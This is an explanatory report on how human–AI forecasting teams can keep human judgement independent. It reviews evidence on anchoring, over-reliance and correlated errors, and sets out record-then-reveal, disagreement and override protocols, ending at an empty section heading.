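# Protocols for human–AI forecasting teams: independent judgement, visible disagreement and override rules

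## How a human–AI forecasting team works and how the human view gets lost

In a human–AI forecasting team, one or more people and an AI model each estimate the probability of the same future event, and the team issues a single probability. Typical events are a company's stock-market filing before a given date, a central bank's next rate decision or the result of a Senate race. The AI side is usually a large language model, the type of system behind ChatGPT, inside software that gathers news and data. The online forecasting platform Metaculus runs dozens of simple versions of this software. According to Metaculus, each one searches the internet and passes the results to a model with a prompt of about 30 lines. The prompt contains questions about how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, and how the event might and might not come about. The software collects five forecasts this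 way and submits an aggregate.

The person in a human–AI forecasting team adds knowledge or judgement that the model lacks, and checks the model's forecast before anyone acts on it. Both jobs require a view that did not come from the model. The *first forecast* is the probability the person records before seeing the model's forecast or anything derived from it. The *final forecast* is the one the team issues after the person has seen the model's forecast and the team has applied its rule for settling differences.

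### Scoring a probability

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over questions. Lower is better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

Forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. This is the lowest possible, because the outcome still depends on chance. A forecaster who says 90% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, as does one who says 50%. The extra 0.04 is the square of the 20-point error. In general, if the true chance is *p* and the forecast is *q*, the expected score is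 *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

*Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares human forecasts with prices on Polymarket, a prediction market. It was published by Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by people it calls Superforecasters, a trained group that it selects on past accuracy. Over 16 races, the Superforecasters scored 0.086 and the market scored 0.101. In Iowa, the Superforecasters gave the eventual winner 52% and the market gave him 43%, for scores of 0.23 and 0.32. But the averages assumed that Mary Peltola would win in Alaska, where counting had not finished. If she lost, they would rise to 0.108 and 0.130. That one race could change either average by more than the gap between them, so 16 questions are far too few to say who is better. A team that judges its model or its people on last month's results has the same problem.

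### Over-reliance, under-use and anchoring

Suppose a person working alone would forecast 40% for an event, and the model forecasts 80%. *Over-reliance* is following the model when it is wrong. If the person sees the model's forecast and settles on 78%, and the event does not happen, the squared error is 0.61, compared with 0.16 for the person's own forecast. *Under-use* is rejecting the model when it is right. If the person dismisses the model's forecast and stays at 40%, and the event happens, the squared error is 0.36, compared with 0.04 for the model's forecast.

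A single outcome rarely shows whether someone under-used the model or over-relied on it, because events with an 80% chance fail to happen one time in five. Those labels can be applied to a record over many questions, or to a case with an identifiable mistake, such as a model that misread the rule for deciding the question. General advice doesn't help much, because telling people to trust the model more reduces under-use but increases over-reliance, and warning them about its errors does the reverse. The team needs someone who can tell which questions to rely on the model for and which not to.

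*Anchoring*, staying too close to a number one has seen, takes that ability away. Someone who sees 80% first tends to start there and look for reasons to adjust. Suppose this person moves only a tenth of the way towards the answer they would have reached alone. They write down 76% if that answer was 40%, and 79% if it was 70%. Because these forecasts are only three points apart and both close to 80%, anyone reading the file would mistake both the serious dissent and the mild reservation for approval.

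A reviewer's agreement is close to worthless as a check when they are anchored on the model's forecast, because agreement is evidence that a forecast is sound only if the reviewer would have objected to an unsound one. In a hypothetical example, 80 of every 100 model forecasts are sound. A reviewer with an independent view approves 90% of the sound forecasts and 40% of the unsound ones, which is 72 plus 8, so 90% of the forecasts they approve are sound. An anchored reviewer approves 98% of the sound forecasts and 95% of the unsound ones, so 80.5% of the forecasts they approve are sound, barely more than the 80% before review.

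Anchoring on the model's forecast can improve a person's Brier score if the model is the better forecaster. People therefore can't tell from the monthly averages that the team has lost its second opinion. The loss becomes visible on questions where the model is badly wrong and nobody objects.

### Why independent errors cancel and shared errors do not

Besides providing a check, a second opinion can improve a forecast through averaging. In the earlier example, the event had a 70% chance. If one forecaster says 90% and another says 50%, each error adds 0.04 to that forecaster's expected score, but their average of 70% adds nothing. If both say 90%, the average is also 90% and the whole 0.04 remains. Over many questions, two forecasters with independent 20-point errors will miss in opposite directions about half the time, so averaging removes about half of the amount their errors add to the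 score. Averaging doesn't help forecasters who always make the same errors, however many of them there are. *Error correlation* measures the extent to which two forecasters miss on the same questions in the same direction.

Forecasters who rely on the same sources tend to make the same errors. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* describes an extreme case from ForecastBench, a public test of AI forecasters, in which the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices in its input. Averaging that model's forecasts with the market's would add almost no independent information. The same post describes a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. Its written rationale for one meeting stated that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A person anchored on a model's forecast depends on the model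 in much the same way. Some builders of AI forecasters design around this problem. According to Metaculus, the best open-source entry in its spring 2026 tournament included xAI's model Grok because of its low correlation with the other models.

Keeping two forecasters apart does not guarantee independence, because people and models read the same news and learn the same habits, such as starting from how often similar events happened in the past. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated progress in AI every year. In the summer of 2026, for instance, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, within the year. Some of the experts behind that account think the method is flawed, and others think the forecasters had a long run of correlated bad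 luck. Either way, a team with a person's forecast of 5% would have learned nothing by averaging it with a model's 5%.

### How accurate AI forecasters are in 2026

The best running comparison comes from Metaculus, which sets a team of ten professional forecasters ("Pros"), chosen for their records on the site, against a team of the ten best AI forecasters ("bots"). For yes/no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. If the event happens, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two teams' probabilities. A gap of 20 points is large. It is the gap when the Pros give 70% and the bots give 57% to an event that then happens. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the series so far.

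| Season | Pros' lead, points per question | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 11.3 | yes |
| Q4 2024 | 8.9 | no |
| Q1 2025 | 17.7 | yes |
| Q2 2025 | 20.03 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | no |

The summer figure, which Wilson published on 1 December 2026, corresponds to 69.8% against 70%. Its p-value is 0.935, which means that if the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94 times in 100. This doesn't prove that they are equally good. In the spring, Metaculus put the 95% confidence interval for the bots' relative score at −4.87 to 2.37 over 99 questions, so either side could have had a modest lead. A typical bot is also not as good as a typical Pro. A team of all 274 summer bots trailed the Pros by 12.08 points, and four of the ten Pros beat every individual bot, as nine of ten had done in the spring.

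Two other results support this. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, in September 2026. It cautions that the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best and that the questions run for about four months. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute, which runs that benchmark, says the main weakness is that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and relies on a statistical extrapolation, which grows less reliable with time, to cover newer questions.

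Good Judgment rejects the parity claim for this reason. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch quotes the institute confirming that the newer models and the Superforecasters have no questions in common, and he asks for a contest with the same questions, start time, information and scoring rules. He adds that Metaculus's Pros are not Good Judgment's Superforecasters, who work in teams. Good Judgment says they worked largely alone and updated little in the 2024 exercise. Hatch says the company has an open invitation to the AI laboratories and has had no reply.

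Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a stake in the answer, but it is right that nobody has tested AI forecasters against Superforecasters working in their usual way. Without that test, nobody can show that Superforecasters are still ahead either. *Not So Fast* relied on Metaculus's earlier seasons, which the Pros won by a wide margin, but the two seasons of 2026 have removed that support. Metaculus's comparison does give both sides the same questions at nearly the same time, though its humans are the Pros rather than Good Judgment's Superforecasters. The results suggest that on short-term public questions, a team of the best AI forecasters is now about as accurate as a team of very good human ones.

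### Why near-parity makes the protocol matter

With the Pros 20 points ahead, a team could use the model as a research assistant and disregard its probabilities. With a model 20 points ahead, the team could publish the model's number and save the salary. At a quarter of a point, the average record gives no help on any particular question, and the averages conceal a good deal of difference. In the spring the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger, as Metaculus found. A team that had ignored the bots would have missed those large wins, and one that had ignored the Pros would have taken the worse forecast most of the time. (Metaculus did not score a combined team, so its figures don't show how much a mixture would have gained.)

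The person who signs the forecast also has to know when to doubt it. Robert de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, now thinks AI is close to human performance. His newsletter Telling the Future (2026) still lists faults: the systems cannot always read web pages that people can, they sometimes misapply probability, and they are sometimes too confident in their reasoning. There is little evidence on other kinds of question. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions (if one thing happens, how likely is another?) when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, and that how well they forecast over long horizons is still an open question.

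According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. It is therefore cheaper to have the model forecast and a person approve the result, but anchoring does the most damage in that arrangement. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, takes a better approach in the same article, treating the firm's AI as another professional forecaster. A team needs a procedure to do that reliably, and must make four decisions when designing one.

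The first is who sees what, and when. Under *free access* the forecaster may consult the model at any time and use it in any way, so the 40% in the example above may never be recorded. A stricter protocol makes the forecaster record it before seeing the 80%. When Metaculus compares bots with its Pros, it similarly hides each group's forecasts from the other to keep the comparison fair.

Next, the team decides how to display disagreement. It can publish an average of 60% without showing that its members were 40 points apart, or it can report that difference, the *disagreement gap*, on a scale it chose beforehand and ask what caused it.

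The *default rule* is the formula or procedure that normally sets the final forecast. It might be an average, or a *tie-breaker*, a second person who judges the question independently. In an *advisor set-up*, the model recommends a forecast and one person accepts or rejects it, so the final decision is made by someone whom the model's number may already have anchored.

The team's last decision is when a person may depart from the default rule. An *override* is a recorded human decision to do so on one question, for example because the person knows that the model worked from an outdated version of the question. Overrides let the team use such knowledge, but without limits on them, people could ignore the default rule whenever they liked. The team has to set these limits before it sees the two forecasts, because afterwards anyone who prefers one of the answers can argue for the rule that produces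 it.

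## What forecasters do when they may use a model freely

A protocol takes time and irritates people, so it has to do better than simply letting forecasters use a model as they see fit. Most of the direct trials on forecasting tested free access, so they provide a baseline for judging protocols. But the main trials didn't record what people forecast before using the model, so they can't show whether any particular person was right to move towards it.

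### How far people move towards the model

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran the Hybrid Forecasting Competition to test whether people and statistical models together could forecast political and economic events better than people alone. One entrant was SAGE (Synergistic Anticipation of Geopolitical Events), a website where forecasters could see a model's forecast next to the question.

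In *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (2020), Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues used a SAGE tournament of about eight months to estimate how much people relied on a statistical model. They randomly split unpaid volunteers into two groups. Both groups saw a chart of past values, such as the exchange rate between the South Korean won and the dollar. One group also saw a forecast from ARIMA, a standard statistical method that extrapolates a series from its own history, and was free to use or ignore it.

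The researchers assumed that a person who sees the model's forecast submits a weighted average:

*y* = *αx* + (1 − *α*)*m*

Here *x* is what the person would have forecast without the model, *m* is the model's forecast, and *y* is the forecast they submit. The weight *α* is 1 for someone who ignores the model and 0 for someone who copies it. The average estimate of *α* was 0.86. At that weight, a person whose own forecast was 40% and who saw a model forecast of 80% would submit 0.86 × 40 + 0.14 × 80 = 45.6%.

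The researchers inferred *x* from the control group because the site never asked anyone for it. They assumed that people who saw the model would otherwise have produced forecasts with the same average and spread as people who did not, then looked for the value of *α* that best turned one set of forecasts into the other. Random assignment makes this assumption reasonable for the group, but the method doesn't show how individuals responded. An average of 45.6% could mean that everyone moved a few points, or that 14 people in 100 copied the model and the other 86 ignored it. The copying would be a serious problem for a team, while the small shifts may not be a problem at all. Abeliuk and colleagues also note that they couldn't separate confidence in one's own view from distrust of the model, since both push *α* towards 1.

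Moving everyone towards the same number also makes their forecasts more alike. If each person keeps 86% of their distance from the model, the variance between them falls to 0.86² = 74% of what it was. The two groups' average variances were 0.073 and 0.052, a fall to 71%. In print, the larger figure belongs to the group that saw the model, but the equation allows only the reverse, so the labels are almost certainly swapped. (The close match is not independent support for the 0.86, because the fitting procedure used the spread of the forecasts as well as their average.)

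People gave the model more weight when it confirmed the answer they already favoured. Abeliuk and colleagues counted a model's forecast as confirming if it was closer to that answer than the group's own forecast was. If the group put the chance of yes at 70%, a model forecast of 85% was confirming and one of 55% was not. Confirmation lowered *α* by about 0.06, and the effect was larger among less skilled forecasters. This is a bad habit because a second opinion is most useful when it disagrees. In the researchers' simulations, the habit did little harm unless the model was poor.

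These forecasters probably should not have given the model much more weight. The ARIMA forecasts were often no better than the people's, and the simulations suggest that trusting the model more on every question would have improved accuracy on some questions and reduced it by about as much on others. There were also signs of anchoring. On one question about the won, the control group moved towards the correct answer as the date approached, while people who could see the model stayed closer to its forecast. But across the tournament, people's own views influenced them more than the model did.

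A chatbot that can give reasons influences people much more than a line on a chart did in 2018. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports an experiment that did record initial forecasts. People who saw a single AI recommendation moved roughly 40% of the way towards it, nearly three times the weight that SAGE's forecasters gave the model, though the tasks and methods differ too much to treat the gap as a trend.

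Only one study has tried to detect the influence of chatbots outside an experiment. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) took 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and compared the community's last forecast before that month with its first forecast after 1 February 2023. The community had moved towards the answers that language models give, but mostly because both were moving towards the truth. Once this is accounted for, the community closed about 2% of its distance from the models (95% confidence interval −3% to 7%).

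This is weak evidence that free access is harmless. Spiro calculates that the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it found. The three models it used (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) came out after the period it examined, so no forecaster could have consulted them. And Metaculus publishes a median, which hardly changes if a minority of forecasters copy a chatbot.

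### Whether individual forecasts improve

*Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) reports on the competition's second trial, which ran from April to November 2019 with 1,085 people and 398 questions. The volunteers described above seem to come from the first trial. The researchers randomly assigned 547 SAGE users to three versions of the site. One version showed news and charts of past data, another added the ARIMA forecast, and the last also let people adjust the model. A control group of 538 people from the same pool used a different website with no charts or models.

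To compare people who answered different questions, the researchers rescaled the Brier scores on each question to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Lower is still better. People who saw only data averaged 0.051, those who also saw the ARIMA forecast averaged 0.039, and those who could adjust the model averaged 0.002. The control group, which had no help, averaged −0.021, but its lead is hard to interpret because it used a different website. The comparison between data alone and data plus forecast is fair, and seeing the forecast made almost no difference. One reason may be that the site had charts and ARIMA forecasts for only 177 of the 398 questions. Another is that people rarely used the tools for adjusting the model.

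Benjamin and colleagues conclude that the forecasts helped skilled people and not average ones. The cutoff for the best quarter of scores, where lower is better, was −0.537 with the ARIMA forecast and −0.472 with data alone. But scores in the ARIMA group were more spread out, with a standard deviation of 1.143 against 0.987. A wider spread would improve the cutoff even if access to the model helped some people and hurt others at random. Because the average hardly changed while the top improved, some people must have done worse with the model than their counterparts did without it.

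The earlier tournament provides better evidence on skill, because Abeliuk and colleagues measured it on 126 separate questions that had no model forecasts. In the baseline case of their regression, the more skilled half of forecasters gave the model a weight of about 0.15, and the less skilled half about 0.07. The more skilled half also gave the model more weight on questions where it outperformed people. Among the less skilled, this tendency was about a third as strong and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Free access seems to suit people who can already tell when a model is right, but a team cannot count on having such people.

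This skill may be teachable. Benjamin and colleagues also randomly assigned some participants to about half an hour of training in probability and in how to balance their own knowledge against a model's forecast. Trained forecasters then did better by 0.56 standard deviations, far more than anyone gained from seeing the model. Because the training covered both subjects, it isn't clear how much of the gain came from better use of the model.

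The larger gains come from a trial with a chatbot. For *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) recruited people online in November 2023 and analysed the forecasts of 991 of them. Each person forecast six quantities for the end of December, including the dollar–rouble exchange rate and the numbers of commercial flights and of migrants arriving in Europe across the Mediterranean. Participants had to exchange at least one message with an AI assistant but could otherwise use it as much as they liked.

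Two of the three assistants ran on GPT-4-Turbo, which OpenAI had released that month. The researchers instructed one to follow the habits of superforecasters, such as starting from how often similar events happen, and the other to be overconfident and neglect those base rates. The control group got an older, weaker model, DaVinci-003, with instructions not to forecast.

The researchers measured error as the distance between a forecast and the true value, rescaled to allow averaging over the six questions. Error was 24% lower than in the control group for people with the superforecasting assistant and 28% lower for people with the overconfident one, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant. This is odd, because when the researchers asked both assistants for forecasts directly, the superforecasting one was closer to the truth on every question. Schoenegger and colleagues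 suggest that talking through a question in numbers may help people even when the numbers are poor.

One question accounts for much of this odd result. It asked for bitcoin's network hash rate, a measure of the computing power behind the currency, and many people seem to have answered with something like the price of a bitcoin, which is far too small. The overconfident assistant led people to much larger numbers, so its group did best. Without this question, the superforecasting assistant reduced error by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%, which is the order one would expect. The researchers decided to drop the question after seeing the results, so these figures are only suggestive.

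The bitcoin question also illustrates under-use. When asked directly, the superforecasting assistant gave a figure that was 49% too low but of the right order of magnitude. Many people who had that assistant open still submitted numbers that were far too small. Either they never asked it for a figure or they disregarded the one it gave. If they had recorded a first forecast and then seen the assistant's, they would have known from the size of the gap that someone had misread the question.

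The trial had no group without an assistant, so it can't show that people with GPT-4-Turbo did better than people on their own, though Schoenegger and colleagues think it unlikely that they did worse. It also doesn't show whether the people added anything to the assistants' own forecasts, because the published figures give the assistants' errors as percentages and the participants' errors in rescaled units, which can't be compared. GPT-4-Turbo had no internet access in this trial and no training data about events after April 2023, whereas the simple bots that Metaculus runs search the internet before they forecast.

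### Why better individuals can make a worse crowd

When an organisation averages its forecasters' answers, the accuracy of the average matters most, and it can become less accurate even when individual forecasts improve. Schoenegger and colleagues tested for this using each group's median forecast. The table gives errors in units of the control group's standard deviation.

| Assistant | Average person, six questions | Group median, six questions | Average person, without bitcoin | Group median, without bitcoin |
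|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Superforecasting | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Overconfident | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

Excluding the bitcoin question, the overconfident assistant cut the average person's error by 29% but nearly doubled the error of the group's median. Shared errors would explain both results. This assistant's own forecasts were too high on all six questions, by 13% to 471%, so people who relied on it would have made fewer wild guesses but missed in the same direction.

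This result is tentative. With all six questions included, the group using the overconfident assistant had the best median, so Schoenegger and colleagues conclude only that they found no consistent damage to the crowd. They did not measure how spread out the forecasts were. Their description of the calculation could also mean that they took the median of people's errors, which would measure the typical person's accuracy rather than the crowd's. Still, *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites an experiment with the same pattern, in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but could harm the wisdom of the crowd.

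Asking several chatbots does not solve the problem. Spiro put 568 resolved Metaculus questions to GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found an average error correlation of 0.77 between them, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. Part of that correlation arises because Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so every pair of errors on a question contains the same outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have a correlation of 1 without sharing any information. The 0.77 therefore probably overstates the true overlap, but agreement among three models is still much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasters.

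The Hybrid Forecasting Competition is the best-known case of a crowd that improved. SAGE's best combined forecast scored 0.3065, about 10% better than the control group's best, which scored 0.3398. (These Brier scores run from 0 to 2 because they add up the errors on every possible answer.) Benjamin and colleagues found that most of this gain came from SAGE's averaging formula and its users' forecasts, not from the models. Applying the formula to the control group's forecasts produced about 31% of the gain. Adding the forecasts of SAGE's own users brought the total to about 97%, and adding the models' forecasts supplied the remaining 3% or so.

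Most of the gain therefore came from SAGE's users. But the winning forecast combined their forecasts with the control group's, so it drew on about twice as many people. Roughly a third of SAGE's users had also never seen a model's forecast. In a more direct comparison, on questions where the strongest model was available, the combined forecasts of people who could see a model scored 6% better than those of people who could not. Including the models' forecasts in the average improved the score by another 2–3%. Neither effect was statistically significant on its own.

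The modest gain is disappointing because people and models had different strengths. One of the best models was about as accurate overall as the human crowd, but their scores on individual questions had a correlation of only 0.3. Knowing which to believe on each question could therefore have improved accuracy a lot, and forecasters with free access to a model achieved little of that improvement. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) reuses 1,055 of the competition's forecasts to test whether a tie-breaker can do better.

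### Copying, checking and reasoning with the model

The most quoted recent figures come from a small pilot study on Polymarket questions, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026). Ming recruited adults in Berkeley, California, and put them in teams of three. Twelve teams worked without a model, and 14 had access to one of four models: a small version of Llama 3.1, a small version of Qwen3, OpenAI's GPT-4o or Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Each team discussed ten questions drawn at random from a pool of 30, which resolved between November 2025 and January 2026, and each member entered a forecast.

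Afterwards, Ming sorted the people who had a model into three styles. "Automators" adopted its answer with little thought of their own, "Validators" used it to check a guess they had already made, and "Cyborgs" reasoned back and forth with it. The scores are Brier scores multiplied by 100, so answering 50% to every question scores 25.

| Forecaster | Number | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
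| People without a model | 35 | 14.7 | 14.4–15.0 |
| Automators | 24 | 10.4 | 9.7–11.0 |
| Validators | 9 | 31.7 | 20.6–42.7 |
| Cyborgs | 9 | 3.8 | 3.5–4.1 |
| Models alone (average) | 4 | 5.5 | |
| Polymarket price | | 3.5 | |

The Validators formed a view first and did worse than chance, but the labels are too weak a basis for counting this against protocols that ask people to do the same. Ming assigned the labels after the event from notes on how people had worked, and the paper gives neither the rules for doing so nor any assurance that whoever applied them was unaware of the scores. In hindsight, someone who enters a bad forecast after consulting a good model looks like a person who used it to defend a guess. The study also did not test a requirement to record a guess before seeing the model's answer, because the Validators never had to do so.

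There were only nine Cyborgs, and they could have come from as few as three teams. The analysis treats members of the same team as independent, although they discussed the questions together. Ming excluded one participant for a score of −0.005, which is impossible because a squared error can't be negative. Excluding that person doesn't show what went wrong in the scoring or whether it affected anyone else.

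The narrow confidence intervals are even harder to accept. An interval of 14.4 to 15.0 for 35 people implies that their scores typically differed by less than a point. A forecaster who gives 82% to the likelier answer every time, and is right 82% of the time, has an expected score of 14.8, but over ten questions, one extra wrong answer adds more than 6 points. Teams with different random sets of questions should therefore have differed by several points through luck alone. Ming acknowledges that the variation is low and inflates some of the effect sizes, but doesn't explain why it is low.

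Ming also writes that the Cyborgs matched or exceeded the market. Their average score of 3.8 was slightly worse than the market's 3.5, although some individuals may have beaten it. Polymarket's prices are public, and the paper describes nothing that stopped participants from looking them up. A participant could have scored about 3.5 by copying the price at the right moment. The planned follow-up study will fix the time of each forecast relative to the market, which implies that the pilot did not.

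Without sorting people by style, the 42 who had a model scored about 13.6 on average, and those without one scored 14.7. The models by themselves did much better, at 5.5, so people who had a model missed most of its benefit. Ming argues correctly that this average hides the differences between styles, but it is also what a manager would get by giving everyone a model and letting them use it freely. Even the Automators, who supposedly adopted the model's answers, scored 10.4, worse than the weakest of the four models, which scored 7.1.

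A team deciding whether to involve people at all needs to compare people using a model with the model alone, and the earlier forecasting trials mostly left out that comparison. Ming cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, among the work in which people with access to a capable model did worse than the model alone. The meta-analysis is not specific to forecasting, so a forecasting team can't use it to estimate how large a loss to expect, but it does make Ming's average seem less likely to be peculiar to the 42 people in Berkeley.

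Ming also gave another 30 people, in ten teams, a small open model adjusted to ask questions and never give an answer. Ming classed nine of these people (30%) as Cyborgs, compared with nine of the 42 (21%) who had an ordinary model. If both models were equally likely to produce Cyborgs, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about four times in ten. The people Ming identified as would-be Automators, who now had no answers to copy, scored 14.9, about the same as people without a model. Participants hated using the question-asking model and rated their satisfaction at 1 to 2 out of 10.

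Permanently withholding the model's answer kept people from copying it, but also deprived them of a forecast far better than their own. A team can avoid that loss by withholding the answer only until each person has written down their own forecast.

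## Recording the human forecast before the model's is shown

In a record-then-reveal procedure, people enter their own forecast before they see the model's. The main free-access trials did not collect these forecasts. The procedure adds one entry per question, and the team keeps each person's original forecast even if they abandon it soon afterwards.

### The steps

Suppose a team wants to forecast whether a company will file for a stock-market listing by 31 March. It first agrees on the exact wording of the question. "File" could mean a confidential submission to the regulator or a public one, and these can be months apart, so the question has to state which one counts, exactly when the deadline falls and which source decides the outcome. The person and the model both work from this wording. Otherwise a 40-point gap between their forecasts may only mean that they answered different questions,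 as many people seem to have done with the bitcoin question in Schoenegger and colleagues' trial.

The person then gathers evidence and enters a probability, the reasons for it and the fact that would change it most. For example, the person might enter 40% because the company has just lost its finance chief, and note that a confidential filing would raise the forecast to 70%. This note helps explain any change the person makes after seeing the model's forecast. Suppose the model gives 80% and the person moves to 70%. The move follows the person's own plan if the model cites a confidential filing that the person had missed, but it looks more like anchoring if the model cites nothing new.

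Next, the software locks and time-stamps the entry. The lock keeps people from revising their forecast once they know the model's. The time stamp shows whether the person and the model had the same news. If the company names a new finance chief at noon, a morning forecast and an afternoon one will differ for reasons unrelated to judgement, so the person and the model need the same information cut-off.

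The person sees the model's forecast only after recording their own. If they then change their mind, they add a second entry with its own time and reason, and the first entry stays unchanged. Someone who goes from 40% to 70% after seeing a model forecast of 80% has moved (70 − 40)/(80 − 40), or three-quarters of the way to the model's forecast. Teams can use the two entries to calculate this fraction for each person on each question, whereas Abeliuk and colleagues could estimate it only for a whole group.

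Forecasters should record their written reasons, as well as their number, before they see the model's forecast. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, had 34 people write answers to staff questions with help from a language model, and tested designs meant to make them think for themselves. Some people who had a correct answer appended the model's text to it, even when the two conflicted. If a forecaster pastes the model's reasons under their own, nobody can tell later which reasons came from whom.

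### Other ways to hold back the model's answer

A team can also make people wait for the model's answer, show it only to those who ask, or let the model supply facts and questions but no probability.

| Design | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast first | The person's own view, on file and open to scoring | A second entry, and perhaps some reluctance to revise |
| Delay | Time to think | Waiting, with no record of what the person thought |
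| On request | Goodwill, since unsolicited advice can provoke resistance | No record; some people ask at once and others never do |
| Facts or questions only | The person from any number to anchor on | The model's forecast, which may be better than the person's |

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared the forecast-first, delay and on-request designs on a nutrition task. They analysed the answers of 199 people recruited online. For each photographed meal, participants identified the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar taste. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but on a quarter of the questions it missed the main source of carbohydrates. Some participants saw the suggestion at once. Others had to choose before seeing it, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it.

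When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion at once picked the right ingredient to remove only 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people using the three stricter designs and 49% for people with no AI. Over all the questions, though, accuracy did not differ significantly between the stricter designs (57%) and seeing the suggestion at once (56%). Those figures imply that when the AI was right, people did somewhat worse with the stricter designs, at roughly 67% against 72%. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so this small loss nearly cancelled the large gain. With a less reliable AI, the stricter designs would probably have improved overall accuracy, and with a better one they might have reduced it.

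The three designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the study gives no reason to expect better final answers from recording first than from a 30-second wait. But recording first preserves people's initial answers, which a wait does not. People without an AI found the right ingredient about half the time on questions where the AI did badly, so many people in the choose-first group presumably found it too and then changed their answers. Their correct answers would appear only in their first entries.

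Buçinca and colleagues report a trade-off between how well a design works and how much people like it, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. On average, people rated the stricter designs as significantly more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but not significantly less trustworthy or less pleasant to use. The reported trade-off is a correlation in which people who liked and trusted the version they had used more did worse when the AI was wrong. That could happen because people who trust an AI follow its wrong advice. The evidence of dislike is better for people who enjoy hard thinking, who gained most from the stricter designs but clearly preferred the ones that showed the answer at once.

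In light of Ming's pilot, a model that supplies only facts or questions seems more useful as one step in the procedure than as a replacement for it. It can help someone gather evidence before the first forecast, and the team can still reveal the model's probability afterwards.

### How the model's answer leaks out early

Many forecasters now have a language model find and summarise the news. A summary that ends with "a filing before April looks increasingly likely" is a forecast without a number. A summary without a conclusion can still imply one, for instance by listing five signs that the company will file and one that it won't. If the same model also produces the forecast, any article it overlooked is missing from both the person's evidence and its own. A team can ask the research model for dated documents and quotations instead of conclusions, and use a different model for forecasting.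 Reading a few sources that no model selected also helps. None of this guarantees independence, so the first entry should list what the person read.

Market prices are harder to deal with because they are good evidence. The model sees them too, and its forecast is sometimes little more than a copy, as with GPT-4.5 on ForecastBench. Suppose a person would say 40% without looking at the market, but sees a price of 75% and averages the two, for a first forecast of 57.5%. If the model copies the market and the team averages the two forecasts, it gets about 66%. The person's forecast has half the weight in that average, but the person's own information has only a quarter, and the market has the rest. The team can avoid this by asking for the first forecast before anyone looks at a price, then treating the price as a third forecast with its own weight.

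Colleagues can also reveal the model's forecast indirectly. If someone who has seen the model's 80% mentions that they are "at about 78", the listener is then anchored on the model's forecast without having seen it. Everyone's entries therefore have to stay hidden until the last person has locked theirs.

When a team updates its forecasts every week, the person making the second forecast already remembers the model's first one, and software can't fix this. So only the person's original forecast is independent of the model, and later ones measure how the person responds to news after seeing the model's forecast. If the question is important enough, the team can bring in someone who hasn't seen any of the earlier forecasts.

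### Keeping the person's number from the model

The model also has to forecast without seeing the person's forecast. A language model that can almost reproduce the market prices in its input may do the same with a colleague's 40%, and the team would then mistake the repeated number for independent agreement. This can happen by accident when someone discusses the question at length with a chatbot and then asks for a probability in the same conversation. They have probably told it what they think, and the answer may depend on those remarks. The forecasting model should start from a fresh session that contains the fixed question text and its own research, without the person's number, reasons or draft report.

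The team also needs to lock the model's forecast before revealing it, because language models can give different answers to the same question. If each run has a 20% chance of landing near the person's number, someone who can run the model up to four times has a 59% chance of getting at least one forecast that close (1 − 0.8⁴). Deciding in advance how many runs to make and how to combine them removes the temptation to rerun the model until its forecast is close to the person's. Metaculus's simple bots already do this.

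### Careless first forecasts

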